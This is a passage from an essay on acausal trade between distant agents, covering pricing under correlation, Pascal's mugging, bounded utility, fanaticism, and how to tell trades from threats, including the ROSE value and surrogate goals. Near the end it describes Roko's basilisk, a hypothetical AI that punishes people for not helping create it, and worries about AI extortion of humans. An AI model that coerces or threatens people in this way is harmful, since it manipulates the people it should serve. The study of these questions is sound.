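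| Price | Chance of a sale | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total | Share of possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 8.1 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 0.8% |
| 25 | 75% | 18.0 | 28.1 | 46.1 | 5.9% |
| 50.5 | 49.5% | 24.5 | 12.3 | 36.8 | 25% |

A seller who considers only his own side asks for 50.5, the price that maximizes his average gain. Compared with charging his cost of 1, this prevents about half of all sales and loses a quarter of the total gain. An agent equally likely to be the buyer or the seller expects half the total gain, which is about 24.5 if every seller charges 1 and 18.4 if every seller charges 50.5. If all sellers reason alike, she should want them to charge their cost.

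The case for charging exactly the cost is weak, though. The loss grows with the square of the mark-up, so charging 10 loses less than 1% of the total. An agent with diminishing returns will prefer to give up a little of the total to gain something in either role. With square-root returns on the gain from each trade, the best price is about 13. *Acausal trade* describes a similar choice between more deals and better ones. Agents with the broadest ideas of fairness probably belong to the largest trade networks, but earn less from each partner.

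Partial correlation weakens the argument much more. Let r be the probability that the agent's choice of pricing policy also settles the price she faces as a buyer. As a seller, she gets the full benefit of a higher price, but as a buyer she has only r times the reason to want a lower one. Her best price is then

(101 − 100r) / (2 − r).

This gives a price of 1 when r is 1, 10 when r is 0.9, 34 when r is 0.5, and about 48 when r is 0.1. For large groups, r is the agent's correlation with those who have other values divided by her correlation with those who share her own. Finnveden's illustrative correlations of 10 and 20 points give an r of 0.5, and so a price of 34. The price is near cost only if the agent thinks that agents with different values choose prices in almost the same way as those who share hers.

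The argument also fails if Bob can predict Alice well enough to know what his help is worth to her. He can then ask each buyer for slightly less than his help is worth to her. No sales fail, and the total gain is the same as at a price of 1, but Bob gets nearly all of it. An agent who has linear values and might be on either side would be indifferent between the two pricing systems. A high price therefore need not waste any of the gains when trades are based on detailed mutual prediction.

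Uncertainty about the seller's cost causes a different problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that no trading rule can guarantee efficient trade when buyer and seller are each unsure how much the other values the good. A rule that pays sellers their cost gives them a reason to make that cost seem higher. Unless Alice can predict Bob accurately, she has to guess his cost, and if her guess is slightly too low, she loses the trade.

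Agents usually know whether they are buying or selling. A seller who knows his role gains nothing by charging 1 and an average of 24.5 by charging 50.5. If he cares only about his own trade, the low prices he might have paid as a buyer are irrelevant. An updateless seller would still keep to the policy that looked best before he knew his role. But a commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* points out that being updateless doesn't determine the terms. If the proposer is a simple program that offers 5% whatever the responder would do, even an updateless responder should accept. And if a single algorithm controls both players, the split depends on how that algorithm weighs their interests, and might be 80 to 20.

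In a large universe, the argument can still apply to a seller who knows her role, if she cares about more than her own trade. Suppose Alice, a clipper, sells something to agents with other goals, who pay her in paperclips. Elsewhere, other clippers are buyers, and they gain when sellers charge less. Alice values their paperclips as much as her own, so she still has an interest in low prices after learning that she is a seller. But this works only if clippers are spread fairly evenly between the two roles. If three-quarters of them are sellers, her best price is about 41 even with perfect correlation, and if all of them are, it goes back to 50.5.

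## Judging offers whose stakes have no upper limit

The larger the benefit to Alice, the weaker the correlation she can accept. This is awkward if her values are linear and Bob's promise can be of any size, because some promise will then be large enough to make her cooperate, however weak the correlation.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun but asks Pascal for his wallet anyway. He promises to bring back double its value the next day, then raises the offer to ten times its value. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times its value. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres.

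The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers days of happy life instead. Pascal thinks 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and so on without limit. Before he hears the new offer, he puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise, however large, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would break even, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days and his expected loss is one, so he hands over the wallet.

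The calculation uses only finite quantities. It works because Pascal named one probability for all promises before the mugger chose what to promise. In an acausal trade, the correlation takes the place of Pascal's probability. If Alice thinks that cooperating raises the probability of Bob's help by 1 in 10 quadrillion, she expects to gain from any promise worth more than 10 quadrillion times what she gives up.

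### Doubting larger promises more

Peter Baumann replies that the probability Pascal gives to the mugger delivering should fall as the promise grows. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects this, because the mugger would use the same magic to supply any number of days. If Pascal doubts that the magic exists, a larger promise gives him no more reason to doubt it.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who tries Baumann's approach. He puts the chance of receiving x days at 1 in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000), so he expects less than a millionth of a day from any promise. The mugger answers that for every promise of x days, 2ˣ of his colleagues are silently making the same promise. Pascal's expected gain now grows without limit as x grows, even if he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion to reflect his doubts about the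 colleagues.

Pascal could choose a probability that falls even faster, but he admits that he would do so only to avoid paying, and the mugger can always invent more colleagues.

### What the counterparty would have to spend

If the mugger is offering a trade, we have a better reason to doubt large promises. A trade has to benefit both sides, and an honest counterparty won't give up more than the act is worth to it. A huge payoff is therefore credible only if the counterparty gives up very little to provide it or values the act very highly. This test follows from Finnveden's two conditions, which also gave the upper limit on how much Alice can gain relative to what she gives up.

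The mugger fails this test. He promises about 2.7 quadrillion years of happy life for ten livres. If ten livres are worth only their face value to him, each happy day must cost him less than a hundred-quadrillionth of a livre for him to profit. He says that Pascal's currency is worth a lot where he comes from, but he also says he can give Pascal any finite amount of money that night, in which case he has no use for ten more livres.

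Hiller and Hasan reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. A being with such powers is unlikely to want Pascal's wallet, so the request is evidence against the powers. If frauds are a million times more likely than such beings to ask a stranger for ten livres, the request lowers the odds that the asker has the powers by a factor of a million. A generous being might give Pascal the days anyway, but then Pascal has no reason to think that the gift depends on handing over his wallet.

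The test also works when nobody makes an explicit promise. Suppose someone tells Alice that if she gives up one paperclip to make 6 staples, a distant stapler will make a billion paperclips. She puts the correlation between their choices at one in a million, so she expects to gain 1,000 paperclips. But the stapler gives up one staple for each paperclip he makes, so he would be giving up a billion staples to get 6. Even if their choices were perfectly correlated, he would make fewer than 6 paperclips. A stapler who reasons as Alice does would refuse this trade, so her estimate of one in a million is much too high.

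Suppose Alice also cares about people, wherever they live. An asteroid is about to hit an inhabited planet in Bob's region. Bob is much richer than she is and could divert it by giving up 1,000 staples. The planet's survival is worth as much to Alice as a billion paperclips. If each correlation is one percentage point, Bob needs more than 100,000 staples in return, and Alice would provide up to 60 million. If she provides 120,000, she gives up 20,000 paperclips for a benefit 50,000 times as large, and Bob still expects to gain. This offer passes the test, although she might be wrong about the correlation.

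Bob's wealth lets him help, but it doesn't make losing 1,000 staples matter less to him relative to gaining 120,000. If he already has so many staples that he hardly notices losing 1,000, he hardly notices gaining 120,000 either. His wealth leads him to ask for less in return only if Alice can offer him something he is still short of.

An agent gives up the least to benefit another when their goals barely compete. In an example from *Acausal trade*, one agent likes staples and another likes green objects, so both make green staples. The staple maker gives up almost nothing by making his staples green, so he could give the other agent an enormous number of green objects in return for very little.

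The test is weakest if some mechanism can supply benefits without using any resources. A counterparty with access to it could keep any promise, so the test can't rule out an offer on the grounds that the counterparty couldn't deliver. Alice then has to ask whether such a counterparty would want anything she can make.

### Which values can receive an enormous payoff

Alice gains from a trade only if her counterparty provides something she values. *Acausal trade* describes a utility function that counts the nodes in a network where every node knows the names of all the others. No distant agent can add to this count, because the nodes in a second network elsewhere wouldn't know the names of those in the first.

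Agents who care about a total are the easiest to trade with, since anyone anywhere can make more of what they want, but they are also the most exposed to large promises. According to *Acausal trade*, agents who care about an average are almost impossible to trade with, because making more of what they value can make things worse. Suppose Alice cares about the average quality of paperclips, and there are already a billion with an average quality of 10. If Bob makes another billion of quality 8, the average drops to 9.

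A mugger can still tempt someone who cares about average wellbeing by promising a longer life instead of more lives. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) points out that one sufficiently long blissful life can raise a population's average wellbeing above any finite level.

Diminishing returns fall between the two. An agent who counts unique flourishing humans, for example, gains less from each extra batch, because a very large number of humans will probably include duplicates. *Acausal trade* also notes that such an agent responds differently to uncertainty about how many others exist. Suppose each helper makes 100 paperclips. For an agent with linear values, a 1% chance of 100 helpers is as good as one helper for certain. For an agent whose utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, one certain helper is worth 10 units, but a 1% chance of 100 helpers is worth only 1.

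The same difference affects weak correlations. Suppose a million agents will do nothing unless Alice cooperates, and her cooperation gives each of them an independent 0.1% chance of helping. About 1,000 will help, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100, so Alice can be nearly sure of getting help even though each correlation is tiny. Now suppose the figure is 0.1% because Alice gives only that probability to her choice being evidence about theirs at all. Then there is a 0.1% chance that all million help and a 99.9% chance that none do. The average is the same, so an agent with linear values treats the two cases alike, but an agent with diminishing returns should prefer the first.

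### Putting a maximum on utility

If an agent's utility grows with the square root of the payoff, the mugger can still win her cooperation by promising more, because the square root has no maximum. An agent with bounded utility can refuse however much he promises. If she could gain at most 1,000 units of utility and would lose 1 by cooperating, she should refuse whenever the correlation is below 0.001.

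For example, suppose Alice's utility from n paperclips is 1,000 × n / (n + 1,000). The first paperclip is worth about 1 unit, and no number of them is worth more than 1,000. The table shows the lowest correlation at which she breaks even after giving up 1 unit of utility, if she starts with almost no paperclips.

| Promised paperclips | Linear values | Bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
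| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 1,000 quadrillion | 1 in 1,000 quadrillion | 1 in 1,000 |

Bounded utility also has odd results, such as preferences that reverse when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. This Alice prefers a 20% chance of 1,000 paperclips (100 units of expected utility) to 100 paperclips for certain (91 units). If all the payoffs are multiplied by 100, she prefers the certain 10,000 paperclips (909 units) to the 20% chance of 100,000 (198 units). Wilkinson accepts this pattern for dollars or apples, where each extra one may matter less. He thinks it makes no sense for moral value itself, since one more unit of value is always an improvement of one unit.

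He also adapts an objection from population ethics. With bounded utility, what someone should do today can depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd because she can't affect it. Suppose Alice can keep 10 paperclips or give them up for a 0.5% chance of 100,000. If no others exist, keeping them is worth 9.9 units and the gamble about 5, so she refuses. If 9,000 others already exist somewhere, keeping them brings her total to 900.10 and the gamble to 900.45, so she accepts. She therefore can't judge the offer without knowing how many paperclips exist in places it doesn't affect. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends an argument of this kind against more recent objections by Russell and Goodsell.

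The protection is also weaker because it depends on what already exists. Alice's decision depends on how much she could still gain compared with what she would lose. If a trillion paperclips already exist, her utility is almost at its maximum, but losing 10 would hardly lower it, so she would accept a large enough promise at odds of about 1 in 100 billion. A maximum of 1,000 units therefore sets no fixed limit on the odds she will accept, and anyone who relies on such a maximum has to work out the remaining gain.

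### Rival offers

An agent with linear values may have another reason to refuse such an offer, since someone else could reward the refusal. In the dialogue by Hiller and Hasan, a stranger suggests that the next person in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days precisely because he refused to give the mugger his wallet. Pascal had considered the remote chance of a reward for paying but not for refusing.

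Hiller and Hasan think an agent may set aside a remote possibility only if the agent can match it with an equally likely one of equal and opposite value. Other small probabilities still count. For example, a small chance that driving worsens climate change matters because driving is more likely to do harm than good.

With stakes this large, the rewards for paying and refusing have to match very closely to cancel out. Paying gives Pascal an expected 100 days and loses him one. If the reward for refusing is equally large and equally likely, he should keep his wallet. If it is more than 1% less likely, he should pay. If both rewards are 100 times larger, a difference of just over 0.01% is enough. So if Pascal thinks the reward for paying is more likely by some fixed percentage, however small, the mugger can make paying worthwhile by promising more. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason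 to think it is more likely. That seems right for a stranger with an incredible story, particularly since his request is evidence against the story. But it means the result depends entirely on Pascal having no relevant evidence.

Agents in an acausal trade may have reason to think that opposing offers don't cancel. Suppose Bob will make 1,000 paperclips if Alice makes staples, and Carol, who dislikes staples, will make 1,000 if Alice doesn't. If Alice thinks her choice is equally strong evidence about both, the offers cancel and she saves her money. But if she has reason to think there are three Bobs for every Carol, two-thirds of the Bobs' offer remains. *Acausal trade* suggests that goals will attract more trade if many agents share them or if they are simple enough to guess. Alice can reason about which goals those are, so she can't simply assume that her possible partners balance.

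Most of Bob's rivals want Alice to spend the same resources on something else, but they don't want the opposite of what he wants. She can choose the best offer or divide her resources between several. This works well when the offers have known limits. If they don't, there may be no best offer, because for every promise she considers, a less likely but much larger one could have a higher expected value.

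### Why many correlated agents raise the stakes

Large numbers also strengthen the case for taking acausal benefits seriously. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues) considers an altruist who mostly believes in causal decision theory but isn't certain of it. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99% of the time. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the closed box B holds either ten doses or none.

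Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life. Under EDT, taking only B saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. If the altruist is 99% confident in CDT and weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, taking both boxes is favored by 0.99 lives to 0.088.

Suppose that other people face the same choice, and that each is one percentage point more likely to take only B if she does. Each of them adds 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, or 0.00088 after weighting. The stakes under CDT stay the same, because her choice doesn't cause anyone else's. With 1,025 such people, the weighted stakes are equal, and with more, she should take only B. MacAskill and colleagues think we can easily expect that many, citing an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10 quadrillion future lives. They say the same argument works for someone who gives some credence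 to FDT.

Correlated agents can also lower the stakes under EDT. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, an altruist chooses between boxes of money for charity, while her evil twin faces the same problem with half the amounts and gives his money to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. Because the twins always choose alike, the stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800 under EDT but remain $10,000 under CDT. Other agents might tend to do the opposite of what the altruist does. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if these agents exactly balanced those who choose as she does. If the agents who do the opposite were more numerous, the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT, but EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

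The argument assumes that hedging between decision theories makes sense, which its authors regard as an open question. Someone who is unsure which theory is right may also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, then unsure how to resolve this second uncertainty, and so on indefinitely.

The argument also resembles Pascal's mugging, because with enough correlated agents it works for any credence in EDT above zero. Nobody would call EDT a Pascalian long shot at 1% credence, but an altruist whose credence is one in a billion needs only about 11 billion correlated agents to reach the same conclusion. Someone who accepts the argument at 1% and rejects it at one in a billion needs a reason other than expected value for drawing a line between the two.

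In a trade between clippers and staplers, the Wager affects how much is at stake but doesn't improve the terms, which don't depend on the total number of agents. A deal that is bad for a thousand clippers is worse for a quadrillion, so an evidential reasoner has a stronger reason to refuse it when there are more clippers.

### Sums over infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite, it probably contains infinitely many agents exactly like Alice. This would undermine the Wager rather than strengthen it, because in standard arithmetic, infinitely many people who save ten lives each save the same total number as infinitely many who save one each. EDT would then rank the boxes equally.

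MacAskill and colleagues fix this with a principle from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, which compares worlds within larger and larger regions around the agent. If one world contains more value than another in every region beyond a certain size, it is the better world. Frank Arntzenius extended the principle to acts by comparing their expected value in each region. The stakes under EDT then grow with the region while those under CDT stay fixed, so the Wager works for any credence in EDT above zero.

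The drawback of this repair is that it makes people's locations matter. Suppose we move everyone whom the opposite-choosing agents save closer to Alice than anyone whom the like-minded agents save, without changing who exists or their welfare. The principle now favours taking both boxes. That conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which two worlds with the same people at the same levels of welfare are equally good. Amanda Askell showed in 2018 that the Pareto principle and some other plausible assumptions together imply that many infinite worlds can't be compared. For Alice, trading might then be neither better nor worse than refusing, nor exactly as good.

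Infinite numbers of agents also make the exchange rate ambiguous. In Finnveden's paperclip example, the acceptable rate depended on the ratio of clippers to staplers. With infinitely many of each, anyone can list them one clipper to one stapler, or two clippers to one stapler, without leaving anyone out. On the first list, each stapler has to make 2 to 3 paperclips for each one that a clipper gives up, compared with 4 to 6 on the second. Counting outwards from one place can fix the ratio. Alice and Bob, counting from their own locations, would get the same ratio if the mix of agents is the same everywhere on a large scale, but they may not if they live in separate universes and no region contains both.

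### For and against extreme gambles

Wilkinson thinks a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a modest good that is certain. He calls this view fanaticism and illustrates it with a choice between two uses of $2,000. One saves a life for certain, and the other pays for research that will almost certainly fail but might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Even if the chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, a believer in expected value should fund the research.

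One of his arguments, which comes from Nick Beckstead, proceeds by small steps. Saving 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After about 37 million such steps, the probability is below the 1 in 10 quadrillion that Pascal gave the mugger. If every step is an improvement, and a chain of improvements always ends in something better than its start, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

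Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has at least one of three unattractive features: it recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a great enough one, it allows an agent to pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it denies that a series of improvements always ends in something better than the starting point. Bounded utility has the second feature, since it allows an agent to pass up arbitrarily large gains.

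Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works out well only over a long run of gambles, and a person lives once. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for someone concerned with her own life, but thinks it has less for moral choices, because many agents make them and, over enough attempts, even the extreme gambles turn out well. This reply fits acausal trade unusually well, since Alice expects similar agents elsewhere to take the gamble too. But their results have to be independent, because repeating the gamble doesn't help if they all lose when the same theory about correlation is false.

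The most serious objection to unbounded utility is that it leads to contradictory choices. In the St. Petersburg game, the house tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays 2ⁿ units, where n is the number of heads. Zero heads has a probability of 1/2 and pays 1, one head has a probability of 1/4 and pays 2, and so on. Each possibility adds half a unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Suppose Alice has linear values and holds a ticket for this game. Any prize will be finite, so she will trade whatever she wins, plus one unit, for a fresh ticket. She is certain to make this exchange, and it leaves her with the same kind of ticket she started with and one unit less.

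Dropping expected value theory, which Wilkinson's arguments don't assume, doesn't remove the problem. If fanaticism is true, someone can design a ticket on which each prize is so large that the small chance of winning it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. The ticket is then better than any of its prizes, and Alice makes the same losing exchange. If her utility is bounded, she never makes that exchange, because no ticket can be better than all of its prizes.

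She can keep unbounded utility and rely on the cost test only if she is certain that every counterparty has limited resources and so can't offer a ticket with unlimited prizes. If she gives any probability above zero to a counterparty that can pay every prize on the ticket, her expected gain from its offer is infinite again.

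## Telling a trade from a threat

Checking how much the counterparty would give up by keeping a promise protects Alice only if the counterparty is offering a benefit. It doesn't help against someone who demands something in return for not doing harm, because they usually give up nothing by holding back.

### How much a threat can extract

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple case in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but would cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

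Alice gives up nothing if Bob pays, so she gains from any payment, however small. The most he would pay depends on what he could lose. If he is certain that she will press the button when he refuses and leave it alone when he pays, he would pay up to $10,000. If refusing makes her only 30 percentage points more likely to press it, he would pay up to $3,000. If he owned $1,000,000 and the button would destroy all of it, both figures would be 100 times higher, although pressing it would still cost Alice only $500.

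The payoffs are structured like those in a trade, because both agents would rather Bob pay than Alice press the button, and they can bargain over how to split the gain. Suppose they split it equally. If they measure the gain from the outcome in which Alice presses the button, Bob pays $4,750, which is half the difference between his loss and hers. If they measure it from the outcome in which nobody makes a threat, there is no gain to split and Bob pays nothing. For the Bob who owns $1,000,000, the choice of starting point changes the payment by $499,750.

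### The usual test and its baseline

*Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes trade from extortion by comparing each to a default option, roughly what each agent would do if it pursued its own values. A trade leaves both agents better off than the default. An extortionist threatens to leave the other agent worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat would usually make the extortionist worse off too.

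Alice is therefore usually considered to be making a threat if, to influence Bob, she would do something worse for herself than her best option without a deal. Pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing except influence over Bob, so she is making a threat. Suppose instead that she has a machine that earns her $500 and happens to wipe out Bob's savings. She would run it even if Bob could never pay her. If he pays her to switch it off, he is compensating her for a real loss, so the least she would accept is $500, as in any other trade where she gives up $500.

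Another test is whether Bob would benefit from a reputation for never paying. He would in the button case, because Alice would have no reason to threaten him. In the machine case, she would still run the machine, and he would lose everything.

Both tests depend on what Alice would otherwise have done, which is often unclear. In an example from *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a man will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if someone pays him $1,000. He is selling a service if the default is that he does nothing, but threatening to let the child die if the default is what a person ought to do. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering people because they assume different defaults.

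*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that when people distinguish trades from threats, they may really be judging whether a practice is good or bad for the average agent. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency threatens egoists, but most people have reason to support it.

An agent can also change the default on purpose. Alice could build a successor that enjoys destroying Bob's savings and would do it even if no one paid it to. By the usual test, the successor is offering Bob a trade when it asks for money to stop. But if Alice built it to make Bob pay, she is making the original threat in another way. To tell the difference, Bob would have to know why the successor has its values, which is hard to find out about an agent he will never meet.

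The baseline can be unclear even if nobody manipulates it. In Treutlein's example of an unstable compromise, two agents can switch to a shared goal at a third agent's expense. Suppose they ask the third agent for something in return for not switching. If the baseline is the outcome in which nobody cooperates, they are threatening the third agent with a loss of 10. But they would gain by switching anyway, so by the usual test their request is an offer to trade.

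Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* distinguishes extortion from a mixed case he calls brinksmanship. An extortionist demands something and threatens harm if the victim refuses. In brinksmanship, an agent demands a better offer within a deal and threatens both to wreck the deal and to do harm. He traces the difference to the default point. In the earlier trade where Bob needed more than 20 staples, Alice would just be bargaining hard if she refused to make more than 21. If she also threatened to melt existing staples, that would be brinksmanship.

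### Which values are open to extortion

Alice can threaten Bob only if she can make things worse by his values. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong says that a utility function is vulnerable to extortion only if it has a "negative side", meaning that a causally disconnected agent can lower its value.

Suppose Bob wants as many staples as possible to exist. If there are none in Alice's region, the worst she can do is make none, which is what she would do anyway. If there are a billion, the worst she can do is melt them all. An agent who wants as little suffering as possible is much more exposed to threats, because Alice can create suffering where there was none, and only her resources limit how much. An agent who cares about an average is exposed too, since Alice can lower the average by making bad staples, even though this agent has little to gain from acausal trade.

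If Bob's values are linear and have no minimum, he is open to a version of Pascal's mugging that uses a threat instead of a promise. A minimum on his utility would limit what he can lose.

Having no negative side doesn't protect Bob from a bad deal. Alice can hold out for nearly all the gain from a trade, but she can't push Bob below what he would have had without her. Armstrong notes that any agent can be "extorted" in this weaker sense.

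An agent that asks for something in return for stopping an activity isn't always making a threat. If one agent wants more green objects and another wants fewer, the first may have nothing to offer the second except to make fewer of them. The first agent gives up something it values by doing so, and the second would be compensating it for a real loss.

### Threats as the starting point for bargaining

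John Nash's 1953 method derives the disagreement point from the agents' threats. Each agent first chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, and the Nash bargaining solution then divides the gains over that outcome. Each agent therefore chooses the threat that will get it the best deal. The disagreement point is the outcome of the pair of threats where neither agent could get a better deal by changing only its own threat.

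Treutlein shows that bargaining from this point can leave an agent worse off than with no deal. In his example, one agent can take an action that would lower its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the other agent's from 3 to −3.

| Outcome | Threatener | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, and each pursues its own values | 3 | 3 |
| Nash solution measured from no deal | 4 | 4 |
| Threat carried out | 2 | −3 |
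| Nash solution measured from the threat | 4.75 | 2.5 |

The victim ends up with 2.5, although it would have had 3 if the two had never dealt with each other. It accepts because refusing would leave it with −3.

Treutlein proves that this outcome is also a dependency equilibrium. If the victim believes that the threatener will do the harmful act unless the victim gives in, giving in is its best choice. The ceiling computed from the no-trade outcome therefore doesn't limit what an agent will give up if it expects harm when it refuses.

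Treutlein objects to using the threat point for two reasons. First, it assumes that agents can commit to acting against their own interests. In the example, the threatener would have to give up 1 unit for nothing once talks had failed. Second, he finds it reasonable to assume that rational agents refuse to give in to coercion, in which case they shouldn't measure their gains from the outcome that the other side threatens.

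### Threats in ECL

Nobody can send a threat in ECL. Treutlein therefore thinks that coercion should matter even less there than in ordinary bargaining.

Treutlein doubts this because nobody bargains in ECL either, yet he uses bargaining theory to predict the terms that agents will settle on. Suppose Bob tries to work out what he and Alice would have agreed to if they could have talked. If agents who can talk get better terms by making threats, the agreement he imagines may favour whoever could have made the worse threat. Treutlein leaves the question open.

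The correlations that make ECL possible also give agents a reason not to threaten. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, an agent's decision to extort others may be evidence that others will extort it. Suppose that in 10% of threats like Alice's, the threatener presses the button, and in the rest, the target pays $1,000. On average, an agent then gains $850 by making a threat and loses $1,900 by receiving one. Alice should refrain if threatening Bob raises the probability that someone threatens her by more than about 45 percentage points. If she belongs to a large group that trades with another group of the same size, she should refrain when her correlation with the other group is more than about 45% of her correlation with her own.

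This argument does not apply to an agent that nobody can harm. If there is nothing Alice disvalues, she gains from threatening others and loses nothing when they make threats. She might still refrain if she is updateless, because she would then choose as if she did not yet know her own values, which could have made her a victim of threats.

### A policy of not paying

Agents that can predict each other in detail can make threats without sending messages. Alice can plan to press the button only if her model of Bob shows him refusing, and Bob can work out that this is her plan.

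Bob could try to deter threats by never paying, since Alice gains nothing by threatening him if she predicts that he won't pay. But she could commit to pressing the button whatever he does, and Bob might predict that and pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no clear solution even when each agent can read the other's source code, and leaves open whether better prediction helps the threatener or the victim.

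The policy is worthwhile only if it deters threats reliably enough. Suppose that agents who pay always face a demand for $1,000. Bob does better by refusing if he then loses his $10,000 less than 10% of the time. If the button would destroy $1,000,000, he would have to lose it less than 0.1% of the time. A small demand backed by an enormous harm is therefore the hardest to refuse. Refusing only some of the time, as an agent might when offered an unfair split, makes less sense here, because the fair price for not pressing the button is zero.

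A policy of never paying keeps Bob's payments at zero, but it doesn't limit the harm he might suffer. The policy deters threateners if they can recognise it and make threats only for gain. A simple program that presses the button whenever someone refuses would do so regardless of his policy.

Bob's position improves if he can retaliate. In an extension of the button example, he has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Bob also has more reason to refuse if many agents could threaten him. He can't meet eleven demands for $1,000, and paying the first may encourage the others.

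Ignorance may protect humans from acausal threats better than any policy. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Yudkowsky's 2014 reply to people worried about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes those who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. Once the AI exists, punishing them uses up resources and can't change what they did, so the AI would prefer that they believe the threat without its having to carry it out. To be sure it wasn't bluffing, they would need very detailed knowledge of how it decides, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to expose themselves to such blackmail. The same ignorance would prevent them from making a trade based on mutual prediction.

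A commenter on the post agrees that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what happens after AI is developed, when this argument would no longer apply.

### The ROSE value

Some bargaining rules reward threats directly. Under the CoCo value, which *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* tries to improve on, the division depends on a contest in which each side maximises its own payoff minus the other's. Alice can win this contest by $9,500 if she presses the button. The rule gives her half of that, so Bob pays her $4,750.

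In 2022 a writer using the name Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In the version for two agents who can pay each other, the agents move in random order. The first agent chooses an act, assuming that the other will do what is best for itself, and pays the other just enough to do what is best for the two of them together. This determines how much the first agent can claim. The second agent then promises the first that amount in return for joining the plan with the highest total payoff, and keeps the rest. An agent's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible orders.

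If T is the highest total the two can reach, and SA and SB are the most that Alice and Bob can each claim by moving first, then

Alice's ROSE value = (T + SA − SB) / 2.

In the button example, the total T is $20,000. If Alice moves first and leaves the button alone, Bob can get $10,000 by himself, so she can claim the other $10,000. If she presses it, Bob gets nothing by himself, but the total falls to $9,500, so she can claim only $9,500. She therefore leaves the button alone. Bob can also claim $10,000 by moving first, so each keeps $10,000 and Bob pays nothing. A button that destroyed 100 times as much wouldn't change this, because the harm reduces the total by at least as much as it reduces what Alice has to leave Bob.

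If pressing the button earned Alice $10 instead of costing her $500, Bob would pay her exactly $10. The rule can also limit the payment for a beneficial act to what the act costs. If Bob can spend $1 to give Alice $1,000,000, and both are certain to keep their word, she pays him $1 under the ROSE value and about $500,000 under the usual bargaining rules.

That result depends on how we describe the sale. In this version only Bob has an act to choose, and the payment doesn't count as an act. If he refuses to help for slightly more than $1, he is acting against his own interests to get more money out of Alice, so his refusal doesn't count under the rule. But if neither can get anything until they agree on a price, each of them can hold out, and the rule gives the midpoint, so something worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer sells for $9.

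The version that limits the price to cost can also seem unfair. Under it, a baker who would otherwise throw away a loaf gets about a cent for it. To recover the cost of the ingredients, he has to agree on the price before he bakes.

The ROSE value is also vulnerable to threats that depend on what the victim does. Suppose Alice can set her button to go off automatically unless Bob hands over $1,000. If she moves first, his best response leaves him with $9,000, so she can claim $11,000. Averaged over the two orders of play, she gains $500. If she demands nearly everything he has, she gains almost $5,000, which is more than the CoCo value gives her for the original button. Her gain is limited by what Bob can hand over, however much more harm she could do.

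The rule protects an agent only if both agents use it, which is a problem in ECL because each has to arrive at the rule alone. Treutlein recommends looking into the ROSE value, but he prefers simple, published rules, and the Nash solution fits that preference much better. Some games also have several ROSE points, so two agents who both chose ROSE might still pick different outcomes.

### Safe Pareto improvements

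Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's safe Pareto improvements address the damage done when agents carry out threats. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* defines them as changes to how agents play that leave each agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents don't have to decide which of them is making a threat or what the right baseline is.

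*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a special case that Baumann proposed in 2017. Bob adopts a surrogate goal, such as protecting a worthless token, and responds to threats against the token exactly as he would to threats against his $10,000. Alice can then threaten the token and expect the same payments. If she still carries out 10% of her threats, Bob's average loss falls from $1,900 to $900, because he loses only what he pays. Alice is no worse off as long as destroying the token costs her no more than $500.

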